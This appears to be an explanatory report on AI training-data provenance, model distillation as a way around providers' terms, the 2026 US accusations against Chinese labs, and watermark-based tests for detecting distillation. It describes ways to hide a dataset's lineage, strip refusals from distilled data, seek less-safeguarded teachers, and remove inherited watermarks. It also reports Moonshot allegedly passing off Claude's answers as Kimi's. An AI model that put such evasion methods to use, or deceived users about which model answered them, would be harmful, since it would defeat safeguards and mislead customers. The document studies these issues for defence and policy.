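Checking whether a licence is legitimate requires knowing where the data came from. Mahari and colleagues built the Data Provenance Explorer, which lets developers filter datasets by licence, source and creator. It also produces a Data Provenance Card, a machine-readable list of a collection's sources, licences and creators. When someone merges two collections, software can join their cards, which is much easier than combining two long written descriptions. Industry standards for listing software components, such as SPDX and CycloneDX,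 now have versions that can record datasets and models.

Such records work only if people fill them in. About 30% of models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they were built from, and 7.1% with their training data. If a developer leaves out a restricted source, the record still looks complete.

Once there is a record, software can check it for conflicts. LicenseRec, a prototype from Jewitt and colleagues, compares the licences along a chain and suggests ones that would satisfy all of them. It found at least one compatible licence for 78% of the conflicts between datasets and models, and for 86% of those between models and applications. The researchers call these conflicts fixable because a suitable licence exists, though the developer might not accept it. If a model's training data is licensed only for non-commercial use, no new licence makes the model suitable for a commercial product,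 so the developer has to choose another model.

LicenseRec can't correct a wrong tag. It would presumably report a conflict with a commercial product based on the Alpaca data if given Stanford's README, but it might report nothing if given the model card, which lists Apache 2.0. A tool that read every document in the repository and reported disagreements would do better here, since the contradiction was visible from those documents alone.

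All these remedies become much weaker once someone rewrites the content. According to a repost of the AlpacaDataCleaned README, titled *Alpaca*, the maintainers replaced about 50,000 entries with data from GPT-4 on 8 April 2023. Stanford's original had 52,002 entries, so very little of it can have remained. Comparing the answers would no longer link the new version to the old one. The link can still be traced because the maintainers kept the name and described the change.

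Someone who wanted to hide the connection could leave out that description, choose a new name and attach a complete licence file. The upload check would pass, the lineage record would start with the rewritten version, and the conflict detector would have no earlier licence to compare with the new one. A search by meaning might still find similar entries, but many matches would be coincidental because instruction datasets are full of common requests, such as summarising an article. It may also be unclear which licence terms should carry over to the rewritten version, because copyright protects a text's wording more readily than its ideas.

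## How is distillation used to get around the terms on a model?

Others can still read a rewritten dataset and compare it with the original. When a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, the public receives only the new model, not the answers. The terms covering those answers are usually a contract with the account holder, and nothing attaches that contract to the new model's weights.

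### How a student learns from answers

The student's developer collects prompts, gets the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training loss is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. Training changes the student's weights to bring the total down, and once the probability has risen to 0.5 the word adds only 0.69.

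Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" first had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model gives to possible outputs. The loss for one token is −Σ p(v) ln q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Lambert says this can't be done through a commercial interface, which doesn't reveal the necessary information.

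The two losses are the same on average, though. A teacher that gives "overcast" a probability of 60% will write it in about 60% of its answers, so a student trained on enough answers is pushed towards the same probabilities, but the developer needs many more queries.

A developer can also use a teacher model to grade the student's work. The best current models depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making attempts and receiving scores. Lambert points out that the student has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. That limits how much a developer can take from someone else's model, but another model can still supply the scores. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way.

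Most distillation is ordinary engineering, like Google's use of it to make its Flash models. Lambert calls synthetic data, which includes distillation, arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day. In a second essay, Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he says that Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, as saying in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

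### Which terms reach the student

Copying a model's weights requires the owner's permission. A student model distilled from it contains no copy of those weights, so the licence on them doesn't apply to the student unless the licence covers distillation.

Providers of closed models therefore rely on their terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited training competing models, and Google had a similar rule for the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models. Under these clauses, a firm can train a small model to sort its own invoices but clearly can't train a general chatbot. Many uses between these two are harder to classify. According to Interconnects, providers have largely not enforced such clauses, and only one prominent company had its accounts restricted before the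 recent Chinese cases.

As with the Alpaca data, the terms may not apply to a developer who only downloads answers that someone else collected. Lambert describes a longer chain, in which a developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, runs a large number of documents through that program and then trains a new model from scratch on the result. He asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. Its training text may include nothing that GPT generated, but GPT's output helped to produce all of it, and it is unclear how many steps a clause about "using output to develop" a model covers.

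Publishers of open-weight models have taken very different positions on the same question.

| Model and licence | Training another model on its outputs |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Forbidden, except to improve Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Allowed, but the name of a student that is distributed must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma, under its original terms (Google, 2024) | Allowed, but a student trained to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative and keeps Gemma's use restrictions |
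| DeepSeek-R1, MIT licence (DeepSeek, 2025) | Allowed, and DeepSeek's release notes mention distillation expressly |
| gpt-oss, Apache 2.0 (OpenAI, 2025) | Allowed, since the licence has no rule against it |

Meta's naming requirement is the only one of these terms that keeps a student model's origin publicly visible. Google's term was broader as written, because Google tried to apply its conditions to any model that acquired the original's capability, rather than to copies of the original's file. Both terms depend on the student's developer admitting where the training data came from.

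### What the accusers have reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained publicly about distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models, and Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

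In a letter to two senators on 10 June about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, The Standard reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese labs and gives far larger numbers.

| Published in 2026 | Company accused | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
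|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February (Anthropic) | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| 10 June (letter) | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September (Anthropic) | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
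| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell within the overlap, more than 120 million of the 151 million would have come after 5 June. Either the campaign grew several times faster around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

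In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies give no count for each company, so their figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, though both presumably cover some of the same activity.

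### Claude's answers under another name

In its September report, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to some people using its models through outside coding tools. Relaying requests this way involves no training, but both labs allegedly also kept exchanges to train on. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of replaying its users' conversations through Claude to make training data, but not of showing them Claude's answers.

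If the allegation is true, this is laundering in its simplest form, because only the name on the text changes. A customer who compared Kimi with Claude during those ten days might have been comparing Claude with itself, and would have credited a good result to Moonshot's engineering.

The customers also lost control of their data. Anthropic says the relayed material included live passwords from several large Chinese companies, which an engineer had typed into what they thought was Kimi. It says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic could describe these conversations because it had received them, which the customers had no reason to expect.

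The evidence here is a provider's log, which has the strengths and weaknesses described earlier. Anthropic can see which requests arrived and what Claude answered. Customers could check whether they saw the same answers only by comparing their records with Anthropic's.

### From queries to training

The allegations combine three claims that need different evidence: that a particular lab sent the queries, that it trained a model on the answers, and that this training made the model much better.

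Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who was behind the accounts. In February it said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced other accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It named each lab "with high confidence" and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

Evidence of training is more indirect. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the lab released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The volume of traffic and the concentration of prompts on a few skills make ordinary office work an unlikely explanation, though office users might also switch to the newest model. In September Anthropic went further and said that Alibaba had used the exchanges to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic may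 have seen such training directly in some cases, since it says several labs also used Claude to build their training systems and SenseTime had Claude launch and monitor training runs.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, but says the lab used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude for research and engineering too, and the 151 million exchanges may include some of that work.

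The US agencies make firmer claims about training, but some of their details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. Yet their list of teachers includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have been used to collect data by mid-2025 or to train a model that was already public. The agencies may mean later updates to R1 and V3 and have given the wrong dates, but they don't say so in the public text. The models they list for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released under a licence that lets anyone train on its output.

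Their most specific claim, about Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, matches one by Kratsios, who said in July that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" for the model, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Anthropic's September account offers little support for this. It describes the campaigns it attributed to particular labs as aimed at its Opus models, and says that nearly all the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day episode went to Opus. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable was an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may know things that Anthropic didn't publish. Testing a finished model for traces of its teacher could in principle help settle such questions.

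### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this largely from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But a lab with few chips might query a rival on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to its own work. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a supporter of sanctions conceded in spring 2026 that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab. Little published since has changed that.

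Lambert doubted the larger claim when Anthropic made its first accusations. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He took the Moonshot and MiniMax figures more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, he estimated that they came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of example answers used to train Olmo 3. But he warned that answers from a given teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. He concluded that distillation wasn't a crucial factor in the labs' later-stage training.

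The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about scale. DeepSeek's alleged total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the number he dismissed. On his assumptions, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic also says that distillation in its own research brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the labs had harvested. Lambert's other points are unaffected. More answers don't remove the need for reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, and he judges from the Chinese labs' published research that they are very good at it.

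DeepSeek has quoted a training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. They are right that this isn't the full cost of the model, but distillation doesn't necessarily account for most of what is missing, since salaries, failed experiments and machines also cost money.

### The other side

None of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba didn't immediately comment on the June letter, and Moonshot hadn't answered the White House a few days before it was due to publish K3's weights, according to Park in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. This leaves outsiders with only the accusers' account of what the queries were for, although the companies' silence isn't an admission.

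In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). After the accusation against Moonshot in July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

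The ministry's second point is stronger. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied that AI companies generally distil one another. Pressed for a yes or no, he said "Partly". Lambert, who quotes the exchange, thinks most startups and research groups with less money than xAI have probably done some distillation too. In February, Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard practice ends and illicit copying begins. Providers had done little to define that boundary while the people crossing it were American academics.

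Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale, and says that fraud typically makes it possible. Lambert would call this abuse or jailbreaking instead, because calling it distillation will make a technique that the whole field uses sound like a crime. Lambert's wording seems right, and fake identities are easier to condemn than distillation. But a provider that objects to being copied would still object if every account had been in its owner's real name.

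The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic argued in a February post that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. In a June letter, summarised by RANE (2026), it asked Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that US labs could share information. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company pressed for tighter controls again in July. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead. That question gives Anthropic reasons both to want the copying stopped and to play down how well it works, so its commercial interest doesn't only favour exaggeration.

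The US companies also face a charge of hypocrisy. Writers, artists and news organisations are suing them, saying the companies trained on their work without permission or payment, and Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, draws the parallel with distillation. The lawsuits don't make the companies' own allegations less likely to be true, but they make it awkward for the companies to argue that a developer needs consent to learn from someone else's output.

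### Do safeguards carry over?

Anthropic said in February that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain" a teacher's safeguards. In September it made the stronger claim that the safeguards "do not transfer". This turns a commercial dispute into a question of safety, and the claim covers two kinds of safeguard.

Some safeguards, such as the account monitoring mentioned earlier, sit outside the model. The claim is necessarily true of these safeguards because the student's developer receives only answers, but it is also true of any model that runs on someone else's computers.

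Other terms are habits trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. The training loss covers only the prompts in the training set, so a student trained on a million answers about programming isn't directly trained to refuse. If the set includes refusals, the student learns to imitate them too. A developer who wants a safe student can keep the refusals or add its own safety training, but one who doesn't can filter them out.

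Anthropic's own research also found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations, even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. This is evidence about what a student model can do, but showing that safeguards are lost would require comparing how often students refuse dangerous requests when trained with and without the distilled data. Anthropic's two reports give no such figures.

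Zhipu's case suggests that a teacher's safeguards can also keep a capability from a student, even if the student never learns to refuse, because the student can't learn from answers the teacher won't give. According to Anthropic, the lab wanted Fable's skill in cyber operations, but Fable's stricter safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu turned to models it judged to be less protected.

Other versions of the claim are weaker. A White House memo of April 2026 warned that distillation can strip away guardrails that keep output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That warning is about political slant, which the student's developer chooses. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its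 own models to avoid those topics. A joint investigation by two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing. But the committees attribute this to the public release of the weights, and the same would be true of an open-weight model that had never learned from a rival.

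### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

A provider can close an account and sue its holder for breaking the terms. Closing the account does little to a student model that has already been trained. To sue successfully, the provider needs a defendant within the court's reach, proof that the defendant was behind the account, and some measure of the loss. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the people it accuses were never meant to be customers, and their names are unlikely to be on the contracts.

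Copyright gives the providers less protection. As with the Alpaca data, it is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in the answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it. Even if a court found a protected work and an owner, the distiller could argue, as the providers do, that training is fair use. The providers would then have to argue against their own position. The distiller's defence might still fail, because a competing model is a closer substitute for Claude than Claude is for a novel.

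Trade secret law is more promising for part of the material. It protects information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which might include the reasoning that a provider deliberately hides, though hardly the answers that any subscriber can read. US law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire one, so the fraudulent accounts could matter more than the training. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology think tank, doubts that this law or the main US statute against computer fraud is adequate against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale.

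### Sanctions and new legislation

In the April memo, the White House committed to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal protest. Uren calls the measures reasonable but compares them to those that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He also criticizes the memo for omitting export controls on chips.

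The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar as cosponsor, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). According to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and publish a list. Officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. The president could freeze a company's assets but wouldn't have to, which leaves room to bargain.

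The bill's assessment would have to cover the role distillation plays in each lab's development, which is the main thing missing from the public evidence. So far, nearly all of that evidence has come from companies that say they were copied and agencies that publish their conclusions without most of the proof.

H.R. 8283 had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A second House bill, announced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing that has helped open models improve. By mid-October, the United States had not placed any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according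 to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

Export law might also apply to distillation. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter that treated remote access to a model as a controlled release of technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that this departs from three opinions the department published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software over the internet without receiving its code is not an export. If the new reading holds, querying a restricted model without permission could break export law as well as a contract. The department's rule of 19 November leaves the question open because it restricts remote access to advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That affects how much computing power a lab can rent, but doesn't stop the lab from collecting a model's answers.

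Supporters and critics of a crackdown disagree about what it would achieve. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, thinks China is content to stay six to twelve months behind, copy at 5% to 10% of the cost and overtake once American investment falters. Lambert relays the opposite view from the investor and writer Kevin Xu, who argues that labs dependent on distillation never learn the techniques needed to take the lead, and that cutting them off might force them to do so. Both predictions assume that distillation explains much of China's progress, which is disputed.

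Mistakes would also harm bystanders. The US agencies advise providers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, so a researcher whom the software wrongly flags could get worse answers without knowing it. Lambert worries that vague penalties would scare American academics and small companies away from Chinese open-weight models, for which they have no immediate substitute.

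Zhipu's record suggests that the Entity List will have a limited effect. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges in June and July to Zhipu, which was already on the list. A listing also cannot recall weights that a lab has already published. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It may then be as hard to identify from the product which company distilled the model as which teacher model it learned from.

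## Does a trained model carry a trace of what it learned from?

A distilled student learns to imitate its teacher's word choices. If the teacher's answers were watermarked, the student may pick up part of the bias that the watermark added to those choices. Researchers call a watermark with this effect radioactive, a term Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in 2020 for marked images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

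### How a student picks up the mark

Suppose the teacher's watermark uses green lists, and after "cold and" the secret key makes "grey" green and "overcast" red. The teacher then writes "cold and grey" more often than it otherwise would. A student that trains on thousands of the teacher's answers learns to expect "grey" after "cold and", as it learns any other habit of phrasing. The student has neither the key nor the watermarking software, but someone who scores its predictions with the key will find slightly more green tokens than expected by chance.

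Distortion-free watermarks can leave a trace too. They preserve the model's probabilities only on average over all possible keys, but the student trains on text made with one key, or two for TextSeal. For any one key, the same words tend to follow the same contexts.

The inherited bias is usually tiny, so detecting it takes a lot of text. Suppose the green lists hold 25% of the vocabulary and a student picks green tokens 25.5% of the time. A 400-token sample would then have about two extra green tokens, too few to detect. A 600,000-token sample would have about 3,000 extra, with a standard deviation of about 335, so z is about 9.

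Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a model can learn a watermark and write marked text by itself. They trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 marked passages, then tested 200-token texts that it wrote without watermarking software. How well it learned depended on the watermark's window, the number of preceding tokens that determine the seed. For Gumbel-max, the median p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with a window of two tokens, 0.006 with three and 0.3 with four. Unmarked text would have a median of 0.5.

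Longer windows are harder for the student to learn. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion windows of two tokens and about 10¹⁸ windows of four. Most of the longer ones appear in the training text once or never, so the student has little chance to learn what usually follows them.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for detecting a watermark in student models whose developers never meant them to learn it. A version of Llama 2 wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and the researchers trained the older Llama 1 on mixtures in which up to 100% of the pairs carried a green-list mark. In a separate experiment with Gumbel-max and 30,000 scored tokens, lengthening the window from one token to four raised the typical p-value from about 10⁻⁴⁷ to about 10⁻³, although the marked training text was almost equally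 easy to detect in both cases.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* Even in a million tokens of text from their Llama students, they found no sign of SynthID-Text once its window was two tokens or longer. The published version of SynthID-Text uses a four-token window. If Claude's version does the same, running the ordinary detector on a suspect model's output is unlikely to reveal that the model learned from Claude.

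### Open weights or only an interface

An examiner who has the student's weights can do better by feeding the teacher's marked answers through the student. At each position, the examiner takes the student's most probable next token and scores it with the key. This tests the student on every context in the marked text, which is where a learned bias should show.

An examiner who can reach the student model only through an interface has to ask it questions and score the answers. Most tokens in those answers follow contexts that weren't in the watermarked text the student was trained on, so they add only noise. Sander and colleagues therefore score a token only if the window of tokens before it also occurs in watermarked text from the teacher. In their experiment, this left 600,000 of about 1.5 million generated tokens to score.

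It also helps to have the exact answers that the student trained on. A provider has them if it knows which accounts the developer used to collect them. If it can't identify those accounts, it has to use similar answers instead. The table shows how much marked training data each setting needed to reach a given p-value.

| Access to the student | Provider has the training answers | Provider has only similar answers |
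|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Interface only | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

These p-values are valid only if the examiner counts each combination of window and token once, as when checking a single text, because a repeated phrase is only one piece of evidence. When the examiner tests a model, the prompts contain marked text, and language models often copy phrases from their prompts. These copies are rich in green tokens even if the student has never trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues therefore skip any token whose window has already appeared in the prompt or, with open weights, earlier in the passage given to the student.

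They checked this rule on a model with no marked training data, for which the p-value should average 0.5. With the rule, it averaged 0.46 with open weights and 0.42 through the interface. Without the rule, it averaged 0.053 with open weights and less than 10⁻³⁰ through the interface. An examiner using the interface who counted each combination once but did not account for copying would have had overwhelming evidence against an innocent developer.

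### TextSeal's distillation experiment

*TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, tested radioactivity on reasoning, the skill at the centre of the current disputes. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion. The teacher wrote four sets of solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems that the student couldn't yet solve. Three sets had different watermarks, each with a window of three tokens, and the fourth had none.

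The researchers kept a solution only if it was complete, passed a check of its final answer and didn't get stuck repeating itself. They trained a separate student model on each set and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Before this training, the student solved 64.5% of them.

| Watermark in the teacher's solutions | Solutions kept | Student's accuracy | Student's p-value |
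|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | Not given |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Every student gained between 10 and 16 percentage points, so the watermarked solutions were still useful for training. The student trained on TextSeal-watermarked solutions did better than the one trained on unmarked solutions, but its lead shrank from 4.4 points to about 2 when the students trained on equal amounts of data. With 1,319 test problems, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

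The ranking of the p-values also depends on how much data each student received. Gumbel-max tends to make the teacher repeat itself, so fewer and shorter solutions passed the filter. With equal amounts of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace, and all three marks remained easy to detect. SynthID-Text ran with only 10 tournament rounds. A separate comparison of weighting methods in the same paper gives 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal, so the exact exponents deserve little trust and matter less than the finding that all three marks passed into the student.

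The experiment gave the examiner the most favourable setting, with open weights and the exact solutions the student had trained on. The examiner could score between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions. A provider that had logged the answers used in training could run the same test on a rival's published weights, but not on a model offered only through an interface.

### A stronger test through an interface

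Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, address this harder case. Their October 2026 study, also from Meta, looks at how the suspect's text would change another model instead of counting favoured tokens. The test has four steps:

1. The examiner collects the suspect's answers in one field, such as mathematics. The teacher then answers other questions from that field with its true key and with 999 decoy keys, which its service has never used.
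2. For each set of answers, the examiner computes the direction in which the weights of a small, clean "probe" model would have to move to make those answers more likely.
3. These directions all look alike, because all the answers are about mathematics. The examiner subtracts the parts that are common in answers from unrelated clean models.
4. The examiner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely the remainder for each key matches the remainder for the suspect.

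The p-value is the rank of the true key divided by 1,000:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

If the suspect model learned nothing from text marked with the true key, that key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first. The chance of a false accusation at p = 0.001 is therefore 1 in 1,000, however the probe processes the text.

The researchers distilled 1,200 student models of 24 types, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 45% of the students and the older interface test detected about 1%. With a one-token window, the figures were 79% and 29%. The new test also worked with SynthID-Text, detecting 96% of one type of student with a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%.

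An examiner in a real dispute would probably do worse than in the main experiments, where the examiner gave the suspect the same standing instructions that the developer had used to collect the teacher's answers. When the instructions differed, the test caught 45% of 100 students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88% of the same type of student when they matched. Detection also fell when the questions differed from the training problems. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 83% of those 100 students on problems from the collection they had trained on, but only 10% on GSM8K and 4% on programming.

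The share of marked training data matters even more. The test did no better than chance when marked solutions made up 10% or less of the training set, and caught more than 90% of students when the share was at least 75%. Chang and colleagues argue that the students it misses are mostly those that failed to learn the task, so escaping detection means giving up the benefit of distillation. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base were an exception in their own results, solving 87% of the GSM8K problems even though the test caught only 24% of these students at a window of three and the 0.1% rate.

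After distillation, compressing the student's weights to 8 bits or deleting a tenth of them lowered detection by at most three percentage points. After reinforcement learning on clean tasks, the test still caught every student at a false-positive rate of 5%. But ordinary training on clean examples of reasoning made the mark hard to detect from the students' text. With a window of one token and a false-positive rate of 1%, the new test then caught 1% of students, no better than chance, and the older interface test caught 15%. A test that used the open weights and the original solutions still caught 82%, so the bias was still in the weights.

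Only the provider, or someone it authorises, can run this test, because the examiner has to choose the keys the teacher uses to generate its answers. With 512 questions and 1,000 keys, the teacher has to generate 512,000 answers for each field, which the provider can then reuse for any number of suspects.

### When the teacher only gives scores

If the teacher only scores the student's own attempts, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek, no watermark in the teacher's text can reach the student, because the student never trains on that text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead. The provider secretly registers a preference between two equally good ways of answering, such as double or single quotation marks in code. The teacher scores each attempt from 0 to 100 on its merits, then adds 5 points if the attempt scored at least 60 and shows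 the registered preference, or subtracts 5 if it shows the opposite. After thousands of attempts, the student leans towards the registered choice.

The share of correct answers that followed a given preference rose by 6 to 65 percentage points with one preference at a time, and by an average of 8 to 15 points with four at once for nine pairings of student and teacher. The students' task performance hardly changed, and usually improved slightly.

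To test a suspect model, the provider compares its answers with those of 100 models from the same family that never received marked scores. In two tests, all eight marked students leaned further towards the registered preferences than any of the 100 models did, which gives p = 1/101, the lowest value possible with 100 comparison models. None of 40 unmarked models from other families crossed the threshold.

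The mark largely survived ordinary further training, especially when it was a preference for a problem-solving method rather than a detail of style. For preferences about method, such as whether a geometry proof uses coordinates, the effect was 15.4 points before 1,024 steps of further training and 15.2 points after. The stylistic preference for ending a mathematics answer with "Therefore" instead of "So" fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points on GSM8K. Two kinds of training designed to remove the mark cut the effect for problem-solving methods to 7.2 and 1.8 points.

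This is good evidence that scores alone can leave a trace, but weaker evidence that the trace shows whose scores they were. Four two-way preferences allow only 16 codes, and any two providers' codes must differ in at least two places, which leaves room for eight providers. The eight successful detections came from only two codes, with four training runs each. More preferences would help, but each one needs two natural alternatives of about equal quality. Building a reference pool is also expensive, because the provider has to train 100 models for each type of student.

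### Losing the mark, or passing it to others

The developer of a student can also weaken an inherited text watermark by training the student further on human writing. When Sander and colleagues did this, the typical p-value with open weights rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is much weaker evidence but still a clear result. Gu and colleagues found that training on ordinary text removed a learned watermark from what their students wrote. The findings are compatible because Gu's team looked for the watermark in short texts, while Sander's team pooled thousands of predictions.

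Pan and colleagues found that deliberate removal could eliminate an inherited watermark while the student kept what it had learned. They also report that watermarks can collide when a student learns from several teachers. Radioactivity is therefore better at revealing distillation by developers who didn't expect a test than at preventing distillation.

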